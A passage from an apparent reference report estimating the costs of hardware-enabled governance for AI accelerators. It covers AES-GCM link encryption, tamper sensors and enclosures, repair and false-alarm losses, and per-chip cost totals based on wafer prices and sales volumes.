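Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM for the data links. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and GCM adds a tag that lets the receiver check whether anyone has changed the message. The hardware can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, so encryption doesn't have to add much delay.

AES with a 256-bit key takes 14 rounds of about four operations for each byte, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50. They add half as much again for GCM, giving 75 operations per byte, and divide by the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

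- PCIe: 128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%
- NVLink: 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%
- Memory: 3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11.4%

The printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory's bandwidth of 3,000 GB a second. That would give 11%, but the printed answer of 0.5% matches 128 GB a second.

Petrie and Aarne call this an order-of-magnitude estimate and describe the NVLink result as a share of "computing power / energy / board space". Those three shares would be about equal only if the accelerator's ordinary processing units did the encryption. They mention that option, in which developers' programs would encrypt data before writing it to memory. Even then, 11% could be too low, because the H100 reaches its full rate on matrix multiplication, while AES consists mostly of table lookups and bit operations. The method is of little use for estimating the overhead of dedicated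 circuits, which they also suggest.

### What dedicated engines take

Chip designers can buy AES-GCM engines as IP blocks, and some vendors publish gate counts. CAST's *AES-GCM Authenticated Encrypt/Decrypt Engine* lists 496,217 gates at 7 nm for an engine that processes 435.2 gigabits a second, or about 1,140 gates per gigabit a second. Rambus' *AES-IP-61 / EIP-61 High speed low latency AES-GCM pipeline, 100Gbps* lists 890,000 gates. Its slower half handles 119 gigabits a second, or about 7,480 gates per gigabit a second.

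For the H100's memory, the calculation with CAST's figure is:

- 3,000 GB a second × 8 = 24,000 gigabits a second
- 24,000 × 1,140 ≈ 27.4 million gates
- 27.4 million × 0.031 µm² ≈ 0.85 mm² at 5 nm, or 1.2 mm² with room for wires
- 1.2 ÷ 814 ≈ 0.15% of the die

The table repeats this for each link and engine (own calculations).

| H100 link | FlexHEG estimate (share of compute) | CAST engines (share of die) | Rambus engines (share of die) |
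|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 0.05 mm² (0.006%) | 0.34 mm² (0.04%) |
| NVLink, 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 0.36 mm² (0.04%) | 2.4 mm² (0.29%) |
| Memory, 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% | 1.2 mm² (0.15%) | 7.9 mm² (0.98%) |

Dedicated engines would therefore take between a seventy-sixth and a twelfth of the flexHEG figure. Most of the gap between the two vendors comes from clock speed. Both engines process 256 bits per cycle, but CAST's runs at 1,700 MHz and Rambus's at 525 MHz. At the same speed, Rambus's would need only 1.8 times as many gates as CAST's, so the low end of the range is probably closer to what a leading chipmaker could achieve. However, CAST's figures come from synthesis before layout, while Rambus describes its engine as proven in silicon.

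Other designs fall in or near this range. An older 65 nm engine from Helion needs about 7,000 gates per gigabit. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting computer memory, gives an area of 0.15 mm² at 45 nm for an AES engine that encrypts 53 gigabits a second. Encrypting all the H100's memory traffic would take about 453 of these engines, or 68 mm². Moving to 5 nm, using the earlier factor of 23, would shrink that to about 3 mm², or 0.36% of the die, without authentication.

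Speed should not be an obstacle either. Secure-IC advertises 64 GB a second for its *AES-GCM Ultra-Low Latency* engine for PCIe, and its *AES-GCM Multi-Booster* reaches 2 terabits a second. Twelve of the faster engines would match the H100's memory bandwidth. Secure-IC does not give the area of either engine in its product sheets.

Encryption takes up a larger share of a chip's power budget than of its area. *Tessera* (2026), a design for encrypting AI models on small devices, projects 0.5 picojoules per bit at 28 nm. At that rate, encrypting the H100's memory traffic would use 12 watts, or 1.7% of the chip's 700-watt limit. Adding half as much for authentication brings the total to 18 watts, or 2.6%. These figures are projected from other designs, and a newer node should use less power. The flexHEG method would imply about 80 watts.

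These figures leave out protection against an owner who attacks the engines to get the keys. Resisting fault injection seems to add little overhead. *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* reports 12% extra area for an engine fabricated on Intel's 4 nm-class process, and *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) reports no loss of speed. Masking against side-channel attacks could take much more area. If it multiplied the number of gates by six, as it did for the logic in Adam's Bridge, memory encryption would take between 0.9% and 5.9% of the die.

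Authenticating memory also requires storing tags. With a 16-byte tag for every 256 bytes, chosen for illustration, tags would take up 6.25% as much space as the data, or up to 5 GB on an H100 with 80 GB. Reading and writing them would also use bandwidth. For a chip whose performance depends on memory, this could easily matter more than the engines.

### Checking only some of the traffic

Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only some of the data when a guarantee processor can't keep up with a link. The two devices first share a secret key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data get a real authentication tag, and the sender attaches fake tags to the rest. The receiver checks a random selection of the real tags. An attacker who changes a block can't tell whether the receiver will check it.

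If one block in ten has a real tag and the receiver checks half of those, each altered block has a 5% chance of detection. An attacker who alters 100 blocks would be caught with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%, but an attacker who needs to alter only one block would usually succeed. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always authenticate the most important messages, such as operation counts.

This method cuts the cryptographic work roughly tenfold but leaves the data readable, so it would not limit which accelerators can work together. The hardware would probably also have to run all the time, because pauses could show an attacker which tags are real. Based on the flexHEG figures, checking a tenth of NVLink traffic would save about 3% of the chip's compute. With dedicated engines, it would save at most about 0.26% of the die. Partial checks make sense for a processor added to an existing system,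 but full encryption on a new chip takes so little silicon that partial checks would save little.

### Encryption that accelerators already have

Much of this hardware is already on the market. Nvidia engineers write in Communications of the ACM that the H100's data-copying engines include circuits that encrypt traffic to and from the host computer, using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. They say the chip does not encrypt its memory because the memory sits inside the package, where they consider it safe from common physical attack tools. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves NVLink unprotected, so H100s that need to communicate securely have to send their data through the host.

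Blackwell closed the NVLink gap. Nvidia says its B200 and B300 systems can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators. VentureBeat reports that the rack-scale system in the next generation, Rubin, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia gives Rubin's NVLink speed as 3.6 TB a second, more than an H100 exchanges with its own memory. By the method above, encryption engines for that link would take between 1.5 and 9.5 mm² at 5 nm. Nvidia apparently considers that area justified by commercial security alone, so it should not count as a governance cost.

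Whether Blackwell also encrypts its memory is unclear. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the B100 does, but could not test one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data in the B200's memory as protected, but lists only PCIe copies, commands from the host and NVLink as encrypted. If Blackwell does not encrypt its memory, memory encryption is the one large item in the table that a governance scheme might still have to pay for.

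Asad and Grunseid also measured how much encryption slows the chips by running the same workloads on eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. Direct transfers over NVLink were 11–18% slower, and small messages took about four times as long. Well-configured software lost 1–3% of its speed when running trained models, but training across eight accelerators lost 10–13%. Some standard software lost 30–40% until Asad and Grunseid changed its settings or patched it. Both work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in low figures, though they published the high ones too.

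For training, the lost speed therefore costs much more than the silicon. Some of the slowdown can be fixed. On the PCIe path, a single host processor core encrypts the data for each accelerator, which limits transfers to about 10 GB a second. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer method in which hardware encrypts the link directly, provided the host, the accelerator and any switch between them support it. The training loss is harder to remove because, according to Asad and Grunseid, it comes entirely from encrypted traffic between accelerators.

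Existing encryption protects the owner's data from outsiders, so the owner can turn it off. On the H100, an administrator can do this by changing a stored setting with a software tool. A governance version would have to lock that setting and take control of the keys. In the flexHEG design, each guarantee processor would create its own key and share it only with approved accelerators. Network switches that combine data as it passes through would also need guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data to combine it.

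The H100 also switches off all its performance counters in confidential mode, because they could leak information about the workload. A scheme that relied on encryption could not use these counters at the same time, which is another reason to give the scheme its own protected counters.

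## What do tamper sensors and protective enclosures cost?

The area estimates so far assume that the owner cannot reach and alter the circuits. Tamper sensors and enclosures are meant to ensure this. Sensors on the die would take very little silicon. An enclosure would cost much more, but nobody appears to have published a figure per accelerator. Petrie and colleagues come closest, seeing "no major reasons to expect a high marginal cost" but adding that the cost will depend on the design.

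Where the protection sits determines which costs it creates.

| Position | Typical components | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| On the die | Detectors, metal shield mesh, keys derived from manufacturing differences | Silicon, wiring and calibration |
| Around the chip or board | Conductive mesh, battery, seal, circuit that disables the chip | Parts, assembly, cooling and repair |
| Around a tray or rack | Locks, seals, cameras, shielded cabinets | Parts and staff |

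### Sensors on the die

Detectors on the die can monitor the supply voltage, clock signal, temperature and light for signs of an attack. A shield mesh works like an enclosure's conductive mesh but sits directly on the silicon, over a sensitive circuit.

*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes a monitor that detected supply glitches of 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds. The test chip ran at 100 MHz, so each glitch was shorter than one clock cycle. An H100 at 1.7 GHz completes about 15 cycles in 9 nanoseconds, so an accelerator would need a faster detector to catch a disturbance lasting one cycle.

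*Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) uses ring oscillators, whose speed changes with the voltage. With 36 of them on a reprogrammable chip, the researchers could tell which part of the chip had been disturbed. A similar detector might need about 500 gates for the oscillator, a counter and the alarm limits (an assumption). Ten in each of the H100's 144 processing units would take:

- 1,440 detectors × 500 gates × 0.031 µm² ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.032 mm² at 5 nm
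- 0.032 ÷ 814 ≈ 0.004% of the die

At the H100's average of 0.86 watts per square millimetre (700 ÷ 814), they would use about 27 milliwatts. Oscillators that never stop could use several times more, which would still be negligible.

Light and temperature detectors are larger analogue circuits, but 1,000 of them would fill only 1% of the die if each took up 8,140 µm², a square about 90 µm on a side.

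Some protection may come from circuits the chip already has. *Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* (2020) finds that an on-chip voltage regulator can weaken glitches, depending on its capacitors and the number of phases it uses. The usual alternative, redundancy such as OpenTitan's lockstep cores, adds area, uses more power or slows the chip.

A shield mesh uses wiring instead of transistors. A mesh over a 0.49 mm² root of trust would cover 0.06% of the die. A mesh over the whole accelerator would compete for space with the wires that deliver 700 watts. It would also protect the less exposed side, because chips like the H100 are packaged face down, with the bare back of the silicon towards the cooler.

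A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as the value each memory cell takes when power comes on. If we assume a key needs 4,096 memory cells, they would take up about 0.0002 mm² at the density of Adam's Bridge. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a PUF made from memory cells does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

Calibrating the detectors will probably cost more than the silicon they occupy. A chip that draws 700 watts at an assumed 0.8 volts carries 875 amps, and that current changes sharply when thousands of circuits start working at once. Engineers would have to set the alarm limits so that the detectors ignore these swings but still react to an attack, and they could confirm the settings only on finished chips.

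### Enclosures around the chip or board

The first security enclosures used a mesh of conductors that a circuit checked continuously, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The circuit needs a battery to keep checking when the power is off. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, so a flat battery could destroy a working accelerator in a warehouse. Putting the battery outside the enclosure makes it easier to replace.

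Newer meshes need no battery because the enclosure itself is a physically unclonable function (PUF). The chip measures the capacitance between the conductors and turns it into a key that decrypts its other secrets. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitance and destroys the key. It is difficult to make the mesh sensitive enough to detect tampering without losing the key when its surroundings change, and an accelerator's temperature varies a great deal.

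Removing the battery saves parts but limits what the enclosure can do. Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Losing the key prevents further use of an opened chip only if the key protected something the accelerator needs to run. If it protected the firmware, one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock every chip.

A radio could replace the mesh. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a transmitter and receiver inside a computer's case that measure how the signal reflects off the interior. A large change from the stored pattern triggers the alarm. This needs few parts and little assembly, but the signal must reach every corner of the case. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) addresses this problem with a surface that can alter the reflections. It also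 rejects the original assumption that an attacker could not predict the signal, so a secure version would probably be more complicated.

Anything meant to stop a hostile owner also needs a way to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three:

- **Capacitors** on the board could send a damaging voltage into the chip. They add parts but need no change to the main die, so they suit existing designs.
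- **Antifuses** spread through the die could permanently disable its circuits. A million of them would stay under 0.1% of an H100 if each took less than about 0.8 µm² with its wiring. They would have to be part of the chip's design from the start.
- **A reactive material** in the package could destroy the chip with heat. Most of the added cost would be in assembly and safety.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, one of the proposal's originators, adds generators of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to hide signals that leak through the walls. He considers physical security "less clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs, and says some of the smaller problems it involves are unsolved. An enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering could leave out the battery, the noise generators and the disabling circuit.

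### Why heat makes an accelerator hard to enclose

A cryptographic card fits easily in a sealed box because it gives off little heat. Suppose the box has 0.03 m² of outer surface, about as much as both sides of an expansion card, and a fan removes 50 watts per square metre for each degree by which the box is hotter than the air. The box would then run hotter than the air by:

- 25-watt cryptographic card: 25 ÷ (50 × 0.03) ≈ 17 °C
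- 700-watt H100: 700 ÷ (50 × 0.03) ≈ 467 °C

The card's wattage and the rate of cooling are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make the second box usable.

One way round this is to put the barrier between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be thin and conduct heat very well. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a copper wall 2 cm thick would make an H100-sized die 42 °C hotter than the wall's outer face, which a chip could tolerate. But a security mesh needs insulation between its wires. If that were a plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, a heat flux of 860,000 watts per square metre would create a temperature difference of 860,000 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 287 °C across it. The mesh would have to use a special material that insulates electrically but conducts heat, or leave the top of the chip uncovered.

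The alternative is to put the cooler inside the barrier and carry the heat out through it. Coolant that warms by 10 °C on its way past a 1,200-watt chip has to flow at these rates:

- water: 1,200 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 0.029 litres a second, or 1.7 litres a minute
- air: 1,200 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 10) ≈ 0.1 m³ a second, or 6,000 litres a minute

An enclosure needs large openings for air cooling but only two narrow pipes for water cooling. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with metallised foam that leaves no straight path inside, but the foam would resist the airflow, so the fans would have to work harder. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to the data centre's water at the enclosure wall. This adds a heat exchanger and probably a pump, and a leak in the loop would be hard to reach.

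The move to liquid cooling should therefore make enclosures easier to build. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that links 72 accelerators, already pipes liquid directly to its chips. An enclosure for such a rack could share much of that plumbing, while one for an air-cooled server would need its own cooling system.

An H100 also needs much faster data connections than a cryptographic card, which exchanges small amounts of data through one connector. NVLink alone carries up to 900 GB a second. Every cable that crosses the barrier needs a protected opening that does not degrade the signal. O'Gara and colleagues also warn of weak points inside the package, where the compute dies and memory join the interposer, the base layer that connects them.

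### Repairs and false alarms

An enclosure is most secure if nobody can open it once it is closed, so a fault in a cheap part can mean the loss of an expensive accelerator. Take the invented accelerator from the first section, which costs $2,000 to make and sells for $10,000. Suppose that each year 1% of them develop a fault that a workshop could normally repair for $500, and that they stay in use for three years. If the enclosure makes those repairs impossible, the cost per accelerator is:

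- valued at the cost of making a replacement: 3% × ($2,000 − $500) = $45
- valued at the selling price: 3% × ($10,000 − $500) = $285

The manufacturer could reduce this loss by opening, repairing and resealing units at a trusted site. That would add shipping and inspection costs and leave the owner without the accelerator for weeks.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip, but one failure affects everything inside. The table shows the chance that no accelerator in an enclosure fails within three years, for two illustrative failure rates.

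| Accelerators per enclosure | 1% fail each year | 5% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 86% |
| 8 | 79% | 29% |
| 72 | 11% | under 0.01% |

A sealed rack of 72 would lose about two accelerators on average at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. Ten spares would add 14% to the number of accelerators in the rack, far more than any governance circuit would add in silicon. Spares work better in an NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches and the rest can keep working if one fails, than in the grid that links Google's TPU accelerators, where data must route around a failed chip.

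Petrie and colleagues say that enclosing each accelerator separately would let operators replace faulty units much as they do now. An attacker would also gain less from opening each enclosure. But every accelerator would need its own barrier, cooling connection and set of sensors.

If the tamper response destroys the chip, every false alarm destroys a working chip. At an assumed rate of one false alarm per thousand enclosures a year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about two a week. Over three years, the loss would be 0.3% × $10,000 = $30 per accelerator, not counting interrupted training runs. O'Gara and colleagues describe a response that erases a key the chip needs to start up. This would be cheaper if the manufacturer could restore the key after an inspection, but the recovery process would itself need strong protection.

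### Locks, seals and cameras around the rack

Protecting the rack or building requires the fewest changes to the accelerator. Data centres typically have cameras already, and Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock video that inspectors use for nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt. Some Cold War seals have reportedly been defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected would probably be difficult.

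*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on this kind of protection. It proposes a checking system that operators could add to existing hardware, in principle using off-the-shelf parts. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the devices are wired correctly, and nobody would need to examine the silicon in detail.

The cost of guards per accelerator depends mainly on the size of the site. Staffing one guard post all year takes 8,760 hours, which comes to $438,000 at an illustrative $50 an hour. That is $4.38 per accelerator a year at a site with 100,000 accelerators and $438 at a site with 1,000.

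*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a design that would need even fewer protected devices. Secure devices would record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) and the time of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that the declared workloads match the record. A few such devices could cover thousands of accelerators, but they can't stop anyone from using a chip outside the data centre.

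AI companies may pay for some of the physical security anyway. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable AI models from theft, calls for shielded rack enclosures, entrances that admit one person at a time and protected cabling. A governance scheme could use the same enclosures and entrances. But the company controls access to them, so a scheme that doesn't rely on trusting the company would have to add its own seals and inspectors.

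### What existing security products show about price

IBM and Private Machines sell the closest commercial equivalents, cryptographic modules with the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how either company's enclosure works. An older IBM module has been broken, but no one has publicly broken the current ones.

The current prices of these modules, payment terminals and commercial seals were not checked for this comparison. Even accurate prices would be poor estimates of an enclosure's cost, because they also cover the processor, software, support and the seller's profit. Level 4 modules probably sell in much smaller numbers than accelerators, so each one carries a larger share of the design and certification costs.

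Payment terminals are a better guide to mass production. Their makers protect the keys inside with tamper switches and meshes, and sell the terminals in large numbers to ordinary shops. However, a terminal gives off little heat, and the criminals it has to deter would gain far less from opening one than a government would from unlocking thousands of accelerators.

Simpler products use cheaper methods. The security module in Entrust's nShield Edge is encased in epoxy behind an outer seal (Entrust, *Physical Security*). Epoxy is cheap to apply, but it traps heat and makes repairs almost impossible. Entrust's larger nShield Connect has vents, with baffles behind them to keep objects out, and a removable lid protected by a seal and tamper switches (Entrust, *Physical security of the nShield Connect*). This design is closer to what an air-cooled accelerator would need, though the airflow would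 have to be much greater.

### Enclosure prototypes since 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of $1,229,000 to Amodo Design and $461,000 to TamperSec, two companies that could work on enclosures. Both grants are for general support, so it is unclear how much went into enclosures. At the $400,000 per person-year assumed earlier, TamperSec's grant would pay for about 1.2 person-years, less than the minimum of two that Petrie and Aarne allow for a tamper-evident enclosure. Neither company appears to have published test results or a cost per unit.

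In August 2025, a project funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund presented tests of a device that physically destroys a chip after tampering at a security conference (BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025)). The tests used Nvidia's P100, an accelerator from 2016. The destructive component cost about $9, excluding the sensors, the modified cooler and assembly. Companies would also need permits, trained staff, safe containment, approval for shipping and a way to dispose of old units. The project had yet to build and certify a container that people could transport without a licence or special handling.

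An essay published by IFP proposes a three-year public programme of about $30 million to develop a tamper-proof enclosure together with a guarantee processor and an interlock. The programme would aim for a prototype that works in realistic conditions (readiness level 5 or 6), after which industry would take over. The essay gives no separate budget for the enclosure and no target for its cost per chip.

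## How much would governance blocks add to the cost of making one chip?

For a vendor that sells a million accelerators, adding governance functions to the existing security processor would cost about $2 to $10 per chip. A new root of trust with security blocks would cost about $30 to $910, and a system with workload checks, link encryption and an enclosure would cost about $140 to $7,900. The silicon itself is cheap, and the ranges are wide mainly because a small loss of performance could cost anywhere from almost nothing to thousands of dollars.

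The cost estimates here are this reference's own calculations, starting from the price of a wafer. They are for an accelerator like Nvidia's B200, which has two dies of about 800 mm² each.

### What a good die costs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the main dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, does not publish its wafer prices. Epoch AI uses these ranges in its estimates of chip production:

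| Process node | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $16,000 | $17,500 | $19,000 |
| 4 nm | $16,000 | $18,500 | $20,000 |
| 3 nm | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |

Epoch's assumed 3 nm wafer price may be too low. Epoch estimates how many wafers TSMC sold by dividing TSMC's revenue by the assumed price, and its 3 nm count for 2025 is 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, the average price was between $20,800 and $22,700 per wafer. The market research firm TrendForce relays one report of about $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000.

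Wafer prices are also rising. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that Taiwanese chip designers had received notice of increases of 10% to more than 20% for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports a smaller rise of 5–10% for TSMC's advanced nodes, though TSMC had not confirmed it.

A common formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

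**dies per wafer = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A wafer is 300 mm across, and Epoch assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, so d is 294 mm. For a die of 814 mm², the size of the H100's, on a $17,500 wafer:

- dies per wafer: 83.4 − 22.9 ≈ 60
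- cost per die, working or not: $17,500 ÷ 60 ≈ $292
- cost per good die at 60% yield: $292 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $486
- cost per square millimetre: $486 ÷ 814 ≈ $0.60

The yield comes from Epoch AI's cost model for the B200, which uses a range of 40–70%, with 60% as the most likely value. A good die would cost $381 with a $16,000 wafer and 70% yield, or $833 with a $20,000 wafer and 40% yield. In a post on defect tolerance, Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, counts 72 H100-sized dies per wafer. Using that count would lower the central figure to $405.

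Two published figures support the result. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the two dies at $900, or $450 each. The cost model *CATCH* (2025) uses $0.25 per square millimetre at 5 nm, which is the price of a $17,500 wafer divided by its whole area, before losses at the edge or to defects.

Dies are a small part of the cost of making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that they account for about 13–14% of component spending on the leading AI chips, while memory reached 63% at the end of 2025.

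### If the die can grow

Making a die larger raises its cost in two ways. Fewer dies fit on the wafer, and each one is more likely to have a defect. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) uses a standard formula for the second effect:

**yield = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α)**

D is the number of defects per unit of area, and α describes how much they cluster. The example for 7 nm uses 0.09 defects per square centimetre and an α of 10. This defect rate matches the one TSMC announced for its 7 nm node in 2019, according to AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm*. For 5 nm, Cerebras cites a reported rate of about 0.1 per square centimetre, or 0.001 per square millimetre.

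Adding 10 mm² to the 814 mm² die would have these effects:

- dies per wafer fall from 60.5 to 59.6, or 1.4%
- 10 × 0.001 = 1% of dies have a defect in the new area
- a good die costs $486 ÷ (0.986 × 0.99) ≈ $498, or $12 more

Extra area therefore costs about $1.20 per square millimetre, twice the average for the die. At that price, a root of trust of 0.1 to 1 mm² would add between $0.12 and $1.20. Ten thousand security blocks, with a total area of 8.5 to 16.9 mm², would add $10 to $20 to each die.

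Newer nodes would not change this cost much. With the same yield, extra area would cost about $2 per square millimetre on a 2 nm wafer priced at $30,000, and about $3 on TSMC's later A16 node if the rumoured $45,000 wafer price in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* is right. The blocks would be somewhat smaller on these nodes.

### If the die is already full

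On a die already close to the lithography limit of about 858 mm², a governance block costs the chipmaker the value of the performance it displaces. That value depends on whether the chipmaker can make enough accelerators to meet demand.

If the chipmaker can make more accelerators, buyers make up for a 1% performance loss by ordering 1% more of them. The chipmaker sells the same total performance but has to make the extra units, which cost 1% × $6,400 = $64 for each accelerator sold. If it can't make more, it loses 1% of its revenue, or $300 to $400 per accelerator at the B200 prices of $30,000 to $40,000 that Epoch cites. For comparison, making both dies 1% larger would cost about 16 mm² × $1.20 per mm² ≈ $20.

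The higher value probably fits the current market better. According to Epoch AI, the four leading designers used 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2025, and two of the memory's main makers were sold out for the year. Packaging was still in short supply in October 2026. When memory and packaging limit the number of accelerators, a chipmaker wants as much performance as possible from each one.

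$400 per 1% is close to an upper limit, because memory controllers, links and cache take up part of each die, and many workloads are limited more by memory than by arithmetic.

### Spare units and faulty blocks

Accelerators have many identical processing units, so a chipmaker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. At the defect rate Cerebras cites, 72 H100-sized dies would have about 59 defects between them. If any defect ruined a die, the formula would give a yield of 46%. Assuming that replaceable units make up 60% of the die and there are enough spares, only defects in the other 326 mm² would matter, and the yield would be 73%. Epoch's yield estimate of 60% lies between these two figures.

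The effect of a governance block on yield therefore depends on where it sits. If a security block inside a processing unit has a defect, the chipmaker can switch off that unit and use a spare. A block on a path that the whole chip shares has no spare, so a defect there ruins the die. If all 10,000 blocks were on shared paths, about 1.7% of dies would fail (16.9 × 0.001), adding about $8 to the cost of each good die.

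Defects in a root of trust would cost little. A 0.49 mm² block would have a defect in about 0.05% of dies, an average loss of 24 cents per die. At $1.20 per mm², a spare copy would add about 59 cents, more than it would save. But if the chipmaker finds the fault only after packaging, it loses the whole $6,400 accelerator. A spare copy would pay for itself if tests on the bare die missed more than about one in eight of these faults.

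Testing takes time on scarce equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the generation before it. Governance blocks would add to the testing time, because the chipmaker would have to confirm that every block accepts a valid licence and rejects a false one. No one has published an estimate of what those tests would cost.

Spare units could also lower the cost of displaced compute. Suppose a chipmaker promises buyers 132 working units out of 144. Ten thousand security blocks would take the space of up to three units (16.9 ÷ 5.7), leaving nine spares instead of twelve. With less than one defect per die on average, nine would almost always be enough, and buyers would lose no compute. But a chipmaker that needed so few spares would probably already sell the extra units as working ones, though it may keep them for other reasons, such as being able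 to switch off units that run too slowly or use too much power.

### How sales volume changes the one-off cost

*Mozart* (2025), a framework for designing chips from chiplets, counts masks, verification, IP licences and software adaptation as one-off costs. The table divides $10 million and $100 million, the low and high ends of Petrie and Aarne's budget, by the number of units each vendor makes. The unit counts are Epoch AI's estimates, with a range for Blackwell.

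| Accelerator | Units | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4.5–5.0 million in total | $2 | $20–22 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.24 million a year, at the rate of early 2026 | $8 | $81 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.085 million in 2025 | $9 | $92 |
| Round figure | 1 million | $10 | $100 |
| Small vendor (illustrative) | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Epoch infers these volumes mostly from company revenue. The TPU estimate is especially uncertain, with a 90% range of 232,000 to 399,000 units for the first quarter of 2026.

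Epoch covers only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. There seem to be no published unit counts for smaller vendors, so the last row is an illustration.

Small vendors could lower their cost per accelerator by sharing a block's design, but each would still have to pay for integration. Suppose six vendors each sell 10,000 accelerators and split a $10 million design. The design then costs $10 million ÷ 60,000 ≈ $167 per accelerator. Integration, at the 15 person-years assumed earlier, adds $6 million per vendor, or $600 per accelerator. The total is $767 per accelerator, about half of the $1,600 that each vendor would pay alone.

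### Three cases compared

The three cases use the following inputs, at $400,000 per person-year:

- **One-off cost:** Reusing the security processor takes 5 to 25 person-years, which is an assumption because nobody has published an estimate. The root of trust and security blocks take 20 to 80, the earlier range for a block that starts from OpenTitan, plus an allowance for a respin. The full system costs from $24 million (57 person-years and a respin allowance) to Petrie and Aarne's maximum of $100 million.
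- **Silicon:** The areas are those found for the H100, doubled for two dies, except that each accelerator needs only one root of trust. The low value assumes the die can grow. The high value assumes it is full and prices the lost compute at $40,000 per accelerator.
- **Encryption:** In tests on the B200, encrypted links slowed well-configured workloads by between 1% and 13%. The low value prices 1% at the production cost, and the high value prices 13% at the selling price.
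- **Enclosure:** Parts and fitting cost $50 to $500, which is an assumption. The high value adds $1,185 for accelerators that nobody can repair and $120 for false alarms, using the failure rates from the previous section.

| Cost per accelerator | Existing security processor | Root of trust and security blocks | Workload checks, link encryption and enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cost over 1 million units | $2–10 | $9–40 | $24–100 |
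| Extra silicon or displaced compute | $0 | $21–855 | $4–754 |
| Dies lost to faults in the blocks | $0 | $0–17 | $0–15 |
| Speed lost to encryption | $0 | $0 | $64–5,200 |
| Enclosure, repairs and false alarms | $0 | $0 | $50–1,805 |
| **Total over 1 million units** | **$2–10** | **$30–912** | **$142–7,874** |
| **Total over 10,000 units** | **$200–1,000** | **$921–4,872** | **$2,518–17,774** |

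The low silicon figures include dies lost to faults. The totals leave out licence servers, certification and the cost of a late launch. The last row is only a rough guide, because a small vendor's accelerator would have a different price and different dies.

If the existing security processor handles the governance functions, the added cost per chip depends only on the engineering effort and the number of chips sold. Even if the effort were ten times the estimate, the added cost would be $100 or less per chip over a million chips.

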